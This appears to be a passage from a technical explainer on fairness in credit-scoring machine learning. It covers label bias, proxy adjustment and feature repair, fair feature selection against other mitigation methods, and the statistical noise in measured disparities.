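All these figures depend on the labels being correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) object in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair models but then measure accuracy against those same labels, which counts some correct decisions as errors.

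To measure the effect, Wick and colleagues needed data with both biased and unbiased labels, so they simulated it. In one experiment they treated the recorded COMPAS labels as the truth, removed records until both groups had the same base rate, and then added label bias to the training data. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the biased labels, but they were more accurate on the unbiased ones, and their advantage grew as the label bias increased. *ABCFair* (2024) also found, on a school-performance dataset that has both kinds of labels, that methods that looked better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

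*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives a theoretical explanation. In its model, the best possible rule approves the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in both. Some good borrowers in one group are then randomly mislabeled as bad in the training data.

Suppose group b makes up a quarter of the population, and the best rule approves half of each group and is right 90% of the time. Past loan officers wrongly labelled half of the good borrowers in group b as bad. Among the people in group b whom the best rule would approve, only 45% now have a favourable label. Because that is less than half, a model that minimises errors against the recorded labels refuses everyone in group b.

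| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint, refuses all of group b | 86.25% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 85% | 90% |

The equal opportunity constraint actually raises accuracy by ten points, although it appears to lower it by 1.25. It works because the mislabelling was random. The good borrowers who kept their favourable label are typical of all good borrowers in group b, so the best rule still has equal true positive rates on the recorded labels. Refusing everyone in group b would violate the constraint unless the model also refused everyone in group a, which would cause far more errors. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best rule at any rate of mislabelling below 100%, provided that group b is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below one third.

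A fairness constraint can exclude the best rule, depending on how the data are flawed. When some borrowers are mislabelled, the best rule appears to have more false positives in group b, so equalized odds would exclude it. In another version of the model, some of group b's good borrowers are missing from the data, and demographic parity would exclude the best rule. If half of them are missing and the rule makes no errors, it approves half of group a but only a third of the remaining records from group b.

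These results concern constraints on the model's decisions. In the example, deleting every feature that reveals the group would also work if one rule were best for both groups. Of the people that rule approves, 79% have a favourable recorded label, so a model that cannot tell the groups apart would also approve all of them. But Blum and Stangl allow the best rule to differ between the groups, and when it does, the model needs to tell the groups apart.

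The objection also depends on how the true labels are distributed. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates and unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends their result to arbitrary data distributions, but still requires the most accurate classifier on the true data to be fair. When Wick and colleagues kept the difference in base rates between groups in COMPAS, fairness reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels until they had added enough label bias, after which it improved accuracy.

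Wick and colleagues also tested biased sampling by making favourable labels rarer in one group's training data only. Two of their three fair methods overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. The third, which enforced parity on unlabelled data without this bias, stayed close to parity. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and predicts different results for selection bias. In its analysis, reweighting the training records corrects selection bias but not label bias, although reweighting was one of the two methods that overcompensated in the experiments.

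The accuracy that a perfect classifier loses under parity depends on the difference in true base rates between groups. If the recorded difference is 0.20 but half of it comes from label bias, the loss is five percentage points instead of ten. The recorded labels alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference is real.

### Measured costs and an adjuster

Sharma, the Upstart researcher who proposed the proxy test described earlier, also measured how much accuracy a model loses when a proxy is removed. On 2018 census data from California, removing education from a model of income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Without education, the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner below a randomly chosen low earner about 113 times in 1,000, up from 104.

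In a synthetic experiment, Sharma varied how strongly a feature revealed the group and how well it predicted the outcome. Removing a feature that the test flagged as a proxy lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 when the feature was highly predictive, and by 0.003 to 0.012 when it was less predictive. Removing stronger proxies did not lower AUC more. This is expected under the information definition, because the loss depends on the feature's information about the label.

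Sharma's proposed alternative to removal is to alter the feature. A lender could, for example, cap the length of credit history at some maximum, so that it no longer identifies older people but still separates new borrowers from experienced ones. The adjuster is a more general method, which learns a correction for each person from the other features:

adjusted proxy = original proxy + g(other features).

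The function g can be a small neural network or a set of boosted decision trees. Training it takes three steps:

1. Compute the proxy test's statistic for the adjusted feature, which is the protected group's highest share in any of ten regions.
2. Add a penalty, λ, times the average squared correction, so that g does not change the feature more than necessary.
3. Change g to reduce the total, and repeat.

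Because a person's assignment jumps abruptly from one region to the next, the training version counts each person partly towards several regions and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The lender needs to know group membership to train g, but not to apply g to new applicants.

On the census data, Sharma adjusted education, which the test had flagged as a proxy for "some other race", a group that makes up about 12% of the population. The table shows the group's highest share in any region and how much each version of the feature adds to the AUC of a model without education.

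| Version of education | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removal | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 | 0% |

These are the three stronger settings of the neural-network adjuster. A weaker one, λ = 1, left the feature almost unchanged. Boosted trees gave similar results, keeping 58% to 92% of the gain. Adding noise was much worse, because it hides information about income as well as about the group.

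In the synthetic experiment, every flagged feature passed the proxy test after adjustment. The highly predictive features kept 68% to 90% of their gain in AUC. For less predictive features, the percentages are unreliable because they come from only three runs and the gains are tiny. For example, one feature had a gain of 0.003 before adjustment and 137% of that afterward.

Sharma measured AUC and the group's concentration in the adjusted feature, but not the gap in the model's decisions, so the experiments don't show whether a lender using the adjuster would treat the groups more equally.

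### Repairing and decorrelating features

An older method, from Feldman and colleagues' *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), gives each feature the same distribution in every group. The bank finds each applicant's percentile within their own group and replaces their value with one shared by all groups at that percentile. If the 30th percentile of income is $20,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other, both values might become $25,000. The bank can't infer an applicant's group from the repaired feature on its own, and the ranking within each group stays the same. Unlike Sharma's adjuster, this method requires the bank to know each new applicant's group.

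Decorrelation is a weaker form of repair. It subtracts from each feature the part that a linear model can predict from the group, as Lin and Booth do with their estimated groups. Each feature then has the same average in every group, but other differences can remain. If incomes vary more in one group than in the other, very high and very low incomes still suggest membership of that group. Some methods leave the features unchanged, so proxies keep all their information about the group. These methods instead change training records to break the link between group and label, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues do in *FITNESS* (2023).

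### FairExp

Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, try to recover lost accuracy by constructing new features before selecting any. The user names the protected attribute and any inadmissible features, through which it must not influence the predictions. Their system, FairExp, then works as follows:

1. It combines and transforms the original features, using arithmetic, logarithms and averages within categories. Each transformation makes a feature more complex, and there is a limit on complexity. German Credit's 21 columns still produce about 7,500 constructed features at the highest level allowed.
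2. Starting with the simplest, it adds features one at a time if they raise the F1 score, and removes any that become unnecessary.
3. It then removes features one at a time if this improves fairness, and restores earlier ones if that helps.
4. From the Pareto front of all the subsets it has tried, it picks the one with the best weighted sum of F1 and fairness.

Salazar and colleagues compared FairExp with Capuchin, which adds and deletes training records until the data satisfy a causal fairness condition. Their main fairness measure compares groups' odds of a favourable prediction among people with the same admissible features. The table shows F1 followed by this measure in brackets, and 100 is best for both.

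| Method | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race | German Credit, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 68 (22) | 66 (52) | 78 (70) |
| Protected and inadmissible features dropped | 61 (87) | 66 (89) | 78 (83) |
| Capuchin | 61 (82) | 64 (98) | 83 (80) |
| FairExp | 64 (81) | 67 (91) | 81 (100) |
| FairExp with leakage tests | 62 (85) | 66 (78) | 78 (67) |

On Adult, dropping sex and marital status lowered F1 by seven points, and FairExp recovered three of them. On the other two datasets, dropping the inadmissible features did not lower F1. But the user had declared only the protected attribute inadmissible, so those two results provide little evidence about how removing proxies affects accuracy.

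Salazar and colleagues claim in their abstract that FairExp is more accurate than other fairness-aware approaches on all three datasets, but in their table Capuchin has a higher F1 score on German Credit. Most of the differences are also within the variation between test folds, which is about three points for FairExp. FairExp's fairness score on Adult averaged 81 but varied by 29 points, so some results were much less fair. Its F1 score on COMPAS is 67 in this table but 55 in another table in the same paper, with the same limit on complexity.

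The search is also slow, taking about 45 hours on Adult, compared with 70 seconds for Capuchin. A separate comparison used only numerical and ordinal features, which left FairExp little to combine. In that comparison, Feldman and colleagues' repair scored 100 for fairness on Adult against FairExp's 32, but its F1 score was 45 against FairExp's 57.

### Does a transformed proxy still reveal the group?

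A transformed feature can look harmless alone and still reveal the group in combination with the others. Sharma's adjuster has this problem by design. The correction depends only on the other features, and the lending model has those features too. A sufficiently flexible model can work out the correction and subtract it:

original proxy = adjusted proxy − g(other features).

Suppose the adjuster adds three years to the credit history of everyone who rents. A model can then treat a renter's adjusted history of 12 years as nine. Together, the adjusted proxy and the other features contain exactly as much information about the group and about repayment as before, so an ideal predictor would lose no accuracy and would discriminate just as much. The losses in Sharma's experiments arise because a real model does not completely undo the adjustment. Capping credit history is safer in this respect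 because no formula can recover the values above the cap, although other features may still help predict them.

Feldman and colleagues' repair can also fail when a combination of features reveals group membership. Suppose income and debt rise together in group a, but debt falls as income rises in group b. After the repair, each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but a person with high income and high debt is still probably from group a.

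FairExp's constructed features vary in how much they reveal about a proxy. One that it selected on Adult is the standard deviation, within each marital status, of an indicator for working in local government. Salazar and colleagues present it as unbiased because its average is about the same for men and women. But everyone with the same marital status gets the same value, so the feature encodes marital status unless two statuses happen to share a value. A decision tree could recover the original categories, but a logistic regression can make less use of them because it gives the feature a single weight. Another selected feature is the share of divorced people among those with the same capital loss. This depends only on a person's capital loss, so it reveals no more about their own marital status than the capital loss does. It can still help a simple model that might not have found the pattern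 in the original numbers.

The version of FairExp with leakage tests uses SeqSel to reject constructed features that depend on the protected attribute. On Adult, it recovered one of the seven lost points of F1, compared with three without the tests. Part of the accuracy recovered without the tests may have come from information about sex, but the difference is too small to be sure.

There is a limit to how much signal any transformation can keep without leaking. Let P′ be the transformed proxy, and suppose it adds nothing about the group A to what the other features already reveal, so that I(A; P′ | R) = 0. Then

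I(Y; P′ | R) ≤ I(A; P′ | R) + I(Y; P′ | A, R) ≤ I(Y; P | A, R).

The last quantity is the information the original proxy provides about repayment among people who share the same group and other features. If postcode predicts repayment only because it reveals race, this quantity is zero, and the bank must give up either the whole signal or the protection. Marital status in the Adult dataset is more promising because it also predicts income among men and among women.

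To check for leakage, the bank can train three classifiers to predict the group: one from the other features alone, one that adds the transformed proxy, and one that adds the original proxy instead. If the second classifier predicts no better than the first, the bank has found no extra leakage from the transformed proxy. If it predicts as well as the third, the transformation has not reduced the leakage.

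A wrapper can also treat the transformed proxy as a candidate feature and compare models that use it with models that use the original proxy or neither. This comparison measures the disparity directly, but if a bank later switches from logistic regression to boosted trees, the new model may be able to undo the adjustment.

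## Feature selection compared with other ways to reduce discrimination

A bank can also narrow the gap between groups without changing its features. It could reweight its training records, add a fairness constraint to training, or set a different approval threshold for each group. These methods usually train far fewer classifiers than a wrapper does, so the bank needs some reason to think feature selection works better. Researchers have produced little evidence on this. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies that change the data to make models fairer. Most reweight, resample, remove or generate records, and few look systematically at features that act as proxies.

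### What a sound comparison needs

Suppose a wrapper built on boosted trees reaches an accuracy of 0.80 with an approval gap of 0.10, while a logistic regression with reweighted records reaches 0.77 with a gap of 0.12. The wrapper is more accurate and has a smaller gap, but boosted trees without feature selection might have had the same advantage. A sound comparison therefore uses the same learning algorithm, training and test records, and measure of disparity for every method. A wrapper that minimises the approval gap will probably do better on that measure than a method designed for equalized odds, but it may do worse on equalized odds.

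Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each method. A wrapper tries hundreds of feature subsets, so it has an unfair advantage over a method that runs once with default settings. The problem is worse if researchers choose the best version by its test results. If 100 models are equally good and their test accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the one with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

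Most methods also have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness. For in-processing, *Where to Intervene?* (2026) describes the same two options as for a wrapper, a limit τ on disparity or a penalty with weight λ. Varying τ or λ traces a curve of accuracy against disparity, and a comparison should use the whole curve. If one method has an accuracy of 0.80 with a disparity of 0.10 and another has 0.78 with 0.06, we can't tell from these two points alone which is better.

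Researchers often summarise a curve by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the Pareto front and a poor reference point. In the bank's three-feature example, with a reference point at accuracy 0.60 and disparity 0.30, the area is 0.044, and it would be 0.039 without the compromise HI (history and income). The area depends on the reference point, so it is useful only for comparing methods measured from the same one.

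Any method should also beat a trivial alternative. The bank could use its full model for some applicants, chosen at random, and approve everyone else. The full model has an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of 0.22, while approving everyone gives an accuracy of 0.60 and no gap. Using the model for 45% of applicants lowers the gap to 0.10 and the accuracy to about 0.70. HI has the same gap with an accuracy of 0.78, so selecting those features is much better than replacing decisions at random. The benchmarking tool Fairea builds this kind of baseline.

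### How the rival methods work

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that gives each training record the weight

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y),

where a is the person's group and y is their label. Suppose the bank has 100 past borrowers from each group, of whom 60 repaid in group a and 40 in group b. A repayer in group a gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, and a repayer in group b gets 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. For defaulters, the two weights are the other way round. The repayers in each group now count as 50 people, so the weighted data show no relationship between group and repayment. The method cannot guarantee equal approval rates, and a model flexible enough to fit every record exactly would ignore the weights.

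The formula also has no parameters to tune. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* compares weights found by genetic search with computed weights and with equal weights for everyone. It uses two fairness goals, demographic parity and similar false negative rates across subgroups.

Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method that trains two models together. One predicts repayment, and the other, the adversary, predicts the borrower's group from the first model's output or internal calculations. Training adjusts the first model to predict repayment well while making the group harder for the adversary to predict. The bank discards the adversary after training.

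The reductions approach turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. The algorithm trains a classifier, measures the gap between groups, changes the weight given to each group's errors, and repeats until the gap is within the limit. The final model is often a random mixture of the classifiers from different rounds, so two identical applicants can get different decisions.

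Group-specific thresholds are a post-processing method and leave the model unchanged. To equalise approval rates, the bank only has to find the right pair of thresholds. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because two error rates have to match across groups, and the method of Hardt and colleagues may require some random decisions.

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, two of these approaches should never do worse than feature selection. Removing the postcode from a logistic regression is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a training procedure that searches every possible set of weights under a limit on disparity will produce a model at least as good. For demographic parity, group-specific thresholds should also do no worse, because the most accurate rule at any permitted gap is a pair of thresholds on the true probability of repayment.

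Feature selection can still work better than other methods in practice, because dropping features can improve a model trained on limited data. Some fairness constraints also make optimisation hard, so training may not find the best model.

### A test with 28 pipelines

The most detailed direct test comes from Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) at Experian, a credit-reporting company. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* compares 28 combinations of learning algorithm and mitigation, including the team's own fair feature selection method. This method works like a filter. It picks 8 or 12 features for their predictive power and fairness, then trains a random forest on them.

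Jones and colleagues compared feature selection with two pre-processing methods: reweighing and the repair method of Feldman and colleagues, which gives each feature the same distribution in every group. Both ran with seven learning algorithms. The in-processing methods were the reductions approach, a neural network with a penalty on the approval gap, and two versions of a logistic regression constrained to limit the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the boundary between approval and refusal. The comparison left out post-processing and adversarial debiasing.

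They used Titanic passenger records, German Credit, Adult with two protected attributes, and four synthetic datasets. For each of these eight problems, they tried two approval policies. One approved everyone with a score above 0.5, and the other approved about 20% of people. They then looked for the most accurate model with a disparate impact ratio above 0.8:

| Method | Versions tested | Best model, out of 16 cases |
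|---|---|---|
| Constrained logistic regression | 2 | 9 |
| Neural network with a penalty | 1 | 3 |
| Reweighing | 7 | 3 |
| Reductions approach | 2 | 1 |
| Feature repair | 7 | 0 |
| Fair feature selection | 2 | 0 |
| No mitigation | 7 | 0 |

Reaching a ratio of 0.8 usually lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with the most accurate ordinary model. The exception was the Titanic dataset, where accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.16 because survival depended so heavily on sex.

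Feature selection did badly in this table, but the comparison favoured methods with an adjustable strength. Seven of the 16 winning models had a ratio of 0.80 or 0.81, so they lost only as much accuracy as was needed to qualify. Fair feature selection had only two settings and one learning algorithm, and a ratio of 0.95 would have counted no more than one of 0.80. Jones and colleagues also took the winners' figures from the most accurate test run, which favours methods with more versions and noisier results.

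With a cutoff of 0.5, a constrained logistic regression did best on one of the synthetic datasets, with an accuracy of 0.65 and a ratio of 0.81, even though the dataset should have suited feature selection well. In this dataset, the group affects the outcome only through certain features, whose averages differ between the groups by one standard deviation. The other features are unrelated to the group, so deleting the features that differ removes all information about it. The constrained model's better result is expected from the theoretical argument, because if the bank tolerates some disparity, a constrained model can keep part of a proxy's signal, while feature selection has to keep or drop the whole feature.

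Jones and colleagues also proposed a summary measure, fair efficiency, which averages performance and fairness over every approval threshold and every strength of mitigation, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. The weak performers on this measure were mainly the support vector machines, some of the logistic regressions and the reductions approach, so fair feature selection did about as well as most other methods. But the untreated models were competitive too. The averages include thresholds so low that the model approves nearly everyone, and at those thresholds even a badly biased model has almost no gap between groups.

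The mitigated models also gave less reliable probabilities. On every dataset, the best-calibrated model had no mitigation. Jones and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. On Adult and Titanic, the best and worst models' scores differed by more than 0.41, so the worst models did worse than always predicting 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25. A bank that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities could not use the worst of these models without recalibrating it.

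### Many-objective feature selection

Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in a test with more datasets. In *Towards fair machine learning using many-objective feature selection*, they compared their genetic search, which optimises complexity, performance and fairness together, with three baselines, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, on 15 datasets. They report that their method was consistently and significantly more accurate and improved both demographic parity and equalized odds.

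AI Fairness 360 is a toolkit of several methods, including reweighing and feature repair (pre-processing), adversarial debiasing (in-processing) and an equalized-odds method that changes a finished model's decisions (post-processing). The strength of the result depends on which of these served as the baseline and how well it was tuned. For example, beating reweighing with default settings would show little about constrained training. Njoku and colleagues also report consistently high hypervolumes, which suggest that the search finds good compromises but are not a comparison with methods that return a single model.

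Pareto ranking becomes less informative as the number of objectives grows. If two subsets differ at random on two unrelated objectives, one dominates the other half the time. With six, this happens in only 1 of 32 comparisons on average, so most subsets end up on the Pareto front and the ranking barely guides the search. *A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection* (2023) therefore uses NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II that spreads the population along chosen directions across the objectives.

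That paper also shows how much computing the search can need. Its search could evaluate up to 968 subsets on German Credit, which has 21 features, and 6,728 on a diabetes dataset with 57 features and 101,766 records. Both limits equal 2(n + 1)² for n features, about four times the maximum for forward selection. Reweighing the same data and training one classifier would take a tiny fraction of the computing.

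The bank then has to choose from a large front. In a doctoral thesis that considers up to fifteen objectives, Njoku (2026) proposes a six-step procedure for making this choice. The procedure involves examining the front by objective, by solution and by feature, and Njoku tested an interactive dashboard for it with 50 participants. Njoku also concludes that no selection method is best in every case. Filters needed less computation, but wrappers gave better models when there was only one objective.

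### Feature selection among ordinary data-preparation steps

Many developers never use specialised fairness methods, so some researchers test whether ordinary data preparation can reduce discrimination. *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, preprint, July 2025) reports 5,940 experiments with common practices on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, Communities and Crime, and a bank-marketing dataset. One practice was "Select Best", a filter that keeps the features most relevant to the label and ignores the protected attribute. Others were rescaling the features, filling in missing values, oversampling, undersampling, adding a penalty to the model, and adding random noise to the inputs, which the study calls mutation testing.

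The study compared 20 runs of each practice with 20 runs of an untreated model. It did not test reweighing, adversarial debiasing or any other specialised mitigation, so its results can show how these practices rank against one another but not against the usual alternatives. All the practices except the penalty are pre-processing methods.

The classification experiments contain 75 combinations of dataset, model, protected attribute and fairness measure. Select Best produced a sizeable improvement in 15 of them, and adding noise did so in 49. Like the filters discussed earlier, Select Best reduces disparity only sometimes.

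The results for added noise look too good. In the regression experiments on Communities and Crime, adding noise gave near-perfect scores on both independence (predictions are unrelated to race) and sufficiency (race adds no information about the crime rate once the prediction is known). No model can satisfy both if race and the crime rate are related, as they are in this dataset. The noise probably also changed the labels or the protected attribute in the data used to measure fairness.

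To compare the practices' costs, Parziale and colleagues calculate

(performance before − performance after) / (disparity after − disparity before).

The paper treats values between −1 and 1 as a good balance. Select Best falls within this range in only 3 of 13 cases, compared with 22 of 27 for rescaling and 22 of 24 for added noise. The paper still names Select Best as one of the generally reliable practices.

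The ratio is a poor guide. When disparity falls by 0.10, the ratio is −0.2 if performance falls by 0.02 and +0.2 if performance rises by 0.02, although the paper associates negative values with improvements in both performance and disparity. The ratio also becomes very large in magnitude when disparity hardly changes. Select Best's ratio of −101 with XGBoost on Adult probably reflects a change in disparity close to zero, not a huge loss of performance.

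Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues (2024) plan the comparison that this study lacks. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* describes how they will test FATE, a genetic algorithm that would choose a sequence of data-preparation steps, against specialised pre-processing methods. The paper is a registered report, which fixes the design before the experiments, so it has no results yet.

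FATE's scoring formula needs a correction. It subtracts an unfairness score that adds up the approval gap, the gap in true positive rates and the disparate impact ratio, but the gaps are best at 0 and the ratio is best at 1. With approval rates of 60% and 40%, the approval gap and the ratio add up to 0.20 + 0.67 = 0.87. With equal rates, they add up to 0 + 1 = 1, so the formula would penalise the equal decisions more. A worked example in the paper has a total unfairness of only 0.10, which suggests that Voria and colleagues mean to use the ratio's distance from 1.

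### FairRF against the standard methods

FairRF, by d'Aloisio and Moussa, is a genetic algorithm that tunes a random forest and alters its training data. It does not select features, but its results show how a wrapper-like search can perform against strong competing methods. The table gives averages calculated from the published results on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Method | Accuracy | Approval gap | Gap in true positive rates |
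|---|---|---|---|
| FairRF | 0.789 | 0.104 | 0.063 |
| Random search over the same options | 0.779 | 0.122 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.781 | 0.137 | 0.083 |
| Support vector machine | 0.779 | 0.156 | 0.123 |
| Logistic regression | 0.787 | 0.169 | 0.134 |

FairRF reduced the approval gap by 24% compared with an ordinary random forest. Random search achieved more than two fifths of that reduction, so that part came from the options available, not from the genetic algorithm. Published tests of fair wrappers rarely include random search, although it is an easy way to measure how much a more sophisticated search adds.

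The study reports larger improvements, including one of 115% over logistic regression in the gap in true positive rates. A gap can't shrink by more than 100%. The study got this figure by dividing the reduction by FairRF's own smaller gap. Dividing by logistic regression's gap instead gives a reduction of 53%.

Another comparison in the study uses different measures for different methods. FairRF appears to have lower recall than the ordinary classifiers, which d'Aloisio and Moussa explain as a normal consequence of greater fairness. But each ordinary classifier's recall equals its accuracy, as always happens when recall is averaged over the two labels in proportion to their frequency. FairRF's recall differs from its accuracy, so it must be averaged differently, and the apparent loss may not exist.

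The specialised rivals were better chosen than in most studies and covered all three types of mitigation:

- The pre-processing methods were reweighing and DEMV, which copies and deletes records to balance the groups.
- The in-processing methods were adversarial debiasing and MAAT, which averages the predictions of one model trained for performance and another trained for fairness.
- The post-processing method adjusted decisions to satisfy equalized odds.

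The study counts how often each method reaches the Pareto front for a given pair of measures. Reweighing with logistic regression did best on the approval gap, and post-processing with a random forest did best on average differences in true and false positive rates. These results are expected, because each method is designed to improve the measure on which it did best. FairRF was more consistent across measures, particularly when accuracy was the other objective.

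To compare FairRF with methods that return one model, d'Aloisio and Moussa average the scores of all the models on its front. A bank would choose only one of these models, and possibly none of them has the average scores. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search scores its candidates on the validation data or the test data. If it uses the test data, FairRF's results are too optimistic.

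### The wider benchmarks

General benchmarks give some idea of what feature selection has to beat. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight decision tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In a quarter of cases, both got worse. No method gave the best trade-off in every case, and the most successful one did so in only 30%. Simson and colleagues later tested seven methods on many more datasets and also found no consistent winner.

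In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Cruz and Hardt ran thousands of model evaluations on tabular data. No pre-processing or in-processing method they tested gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than training the most accurate model available and adjusting its thresholds for each group. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because the methods were built on different underlying models and the resulting models satisfied the fairness constraint to different degrees. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first undo the effect of each mitigation by choosing group-specific thresholds that make the model as accurate as possible again. They then post-process all the models to the same level of disparity and compare them.

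Neither benchmark includes a fair wrapper, but Cruz and Hardt's result makes group-specific thresholds the most important method still to be compared with one. If the bank may use each applicant's group in its decisions, it should expect training on all its features and adjusting the thresholds by group to give at least as good a trade-off as a wrapper, unless tests show otherwise. If the bank may not use the group, the relevant alternatives are reweighing, adversarial debiasing and constrained training.

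FairPrep, the software from *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), could run part of such a test. It runs pre-processing methods on the same datasets and models, and measures how each method changes the data and the predictions. A researcher could add feature selection to it fairly easily. However, FairPrep focuses on pre-processing and yes-or-no predictions, so a full comparison would need other software for in-processing and post-processing methods.

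### Missing head-to-head tests

No published test appears to compare a fairness-aware wrapper with group-specific thresholds, adversarial debiasing and the reductions approach on the same classifier and data splits. The comparison with AI Fairness 360 comes closest. Brookhouse and Freitas tested LGAFFS only against other feature sets and another genetic algorithm. The methods compared with FairExp included Feldman and colleagues' repair and Capuchin, both pre-processing methods.

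A good test would take little computation. For Adult's 14 original features, a researcher could train a logistic regression on all 16,383 subsets and plot the entire Pareto front, so the result would not depend on the quality of the search. The same plot could show the curves for reweighing, constrained training and group-specific thresholds applied to a logistic regression on all the features. If the wrapper's front was below the other curves everywhere, a better genetic algorithm could not raise it.

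### Running cost, group data and explanation

Until someone runs such a test, a bank may have to choose a method on practical grounds. Every method in the table needs the protected attribute in the training or validation data, but only some also need it for each new applicant.

| Method | Classifiers to train | Group needed for new applicants? | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Hundreds to thousands | No | Easy to say which features the model uses, harder to say why the search dropped the others |
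| Fair filter | One | No | Easy if the tests are simple |
| Reweighing | One | No | The rule for the weights is simple, but their effect on a given decision is hard to trace |
| Adversarial debiasing | One, plus an adversary | No | Hard, because the change is spread across the whole model |
| Reductions approach | Usually tens | No | Hard if the final model is a random mixture |
| Feature repair | One | Yes | Moderate, because the model sees altered values |
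| Group-specific thresholds | None beyond the original | Yes | Easy to state, but the bank must justify treating the groups differently |
| FairRF | Hundreds | Yes | Hard, because the model learns from deliberately altered group data |

The number of classifiers is only a rough guide to running time. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, pre-processing methods were about as fast as ordinary training. The reductions approach took more than 50 seconds on average with boosted trees, and one of the constrained logistic regressions sometimes took more than 100 seconds because its optimiser got stuck. FairRF took about ten minutes per run on a machine with 32 processors. Even a wrapper that runs overnight may be practical for a bank that retrains its model once a year. Running time matters more if the bank retrains every week or has hundreds of features.

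The wrapper has the practical advantage of producing an ordinary model with fewer inputs. The bank doesn't have to collect the dropped features, and applicants can see which information the model uses.

The bank can also combine methods. It could reweigh its records before the search, so that the wrapper trains every candidate on the weighted data, or select features first and adjust the thresholds afterwards. If the bank will equalise approval rates with group-specific thresholds, the wrapper should apply those thresholds to each candidate before scoring it. Otherwise, the search may discard a predictive feature to close a gap that the thresholds would have closed with a smaller loss of accuracy.

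## Do the gains hold on new data?

A wrapper measures the disparity of its winning subset on past borrowers, but the bank wants a small disparity among future applicants. The two can differ for three reasons. The search may have overfitted its validation folds, picking a subset whose small disparity was partly luck. The selection may be unstable, so that another random split of the same records would have produced a different subset. And the applicants may change after the bank starts using the model. More records from the same population reduce overfitting and instability, but they don't protect against a change of population.

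### How a subset can look fair by chance

With n_a and n_b people in the two groups and true approval rates p_a and p_b, the measured approval gap has a standard error of

√[p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b].

With 50 people in each group and an approval rate of 0.5 in both, each term is 0.25/50 = 0.005, so the standard error is √0.01 = 0.10. The true gap is zero, but the bank would measure a gap above 0.10 in about a third of such samples. The next table keeps both approval rates at 0.5 and shows how the standard error depends on the smaller group's size.

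| People in each group | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |
| 950 and 50 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |
| 990 and 10 | 0.16 | ±0.31 |

Although the last three rows all have 1,000 people, the error is five times larger when one group has only ten. Equal opportunity estimates are noisier because they use only people who would repay. If 30 of the 50 people in one group and 20 of the 50 in the other repay, and both true positive rates are 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

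Suppose a search scores 1,000 subsets that all have a true gap of 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10. If the errors were independent, about 26 subsets would have a measured gap below 0.01, and a search for the smallest gap would pick one of them. The number is usually smaller in practice, because every subset is evaluated on the same people and the errors tend to be correlated.

If the errors are roughly normal, the luckiest of m subsets has an average error of at most √(2 ln m) standard errors, however strongly the errors are correlated. This limit is 4.4 standard errors for the 16,383 subsets of Adult's 14 features. To halve that factor, the bank would have to cut its search to about 11 subsets. It could instead halve the standard error by using four times as many records, so more data usually helps more than a shorter search.

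### Combinations of attributes

A model may treat women and older people fairly but not older women. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for analysing model performance, notes that checking combinations of attributes creates many small groups. Six races, three age bands and two sexes make 36 groups. Even if a model treated all of them alike, testing each one at the 5% level would produce nearly two false alarms on average.

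Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be for a test to detect discrimination. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only if the model refuses at least nine of them. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the smallest group that can show a significant disadvantage has 35 members, and the model must refuse all of them.

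They also trained a model on 20 random splits of COMPAS to compare their test with a common rule that flags any gap above 0.10. For one small group, the gap exceeded 0.10 in about half of the splits but was never statistically significant under their test. On Adult, one large group had a gap that was below 0.10 but statistically significant. A bank therefore needs to know both the size of a gap and its margin of error.

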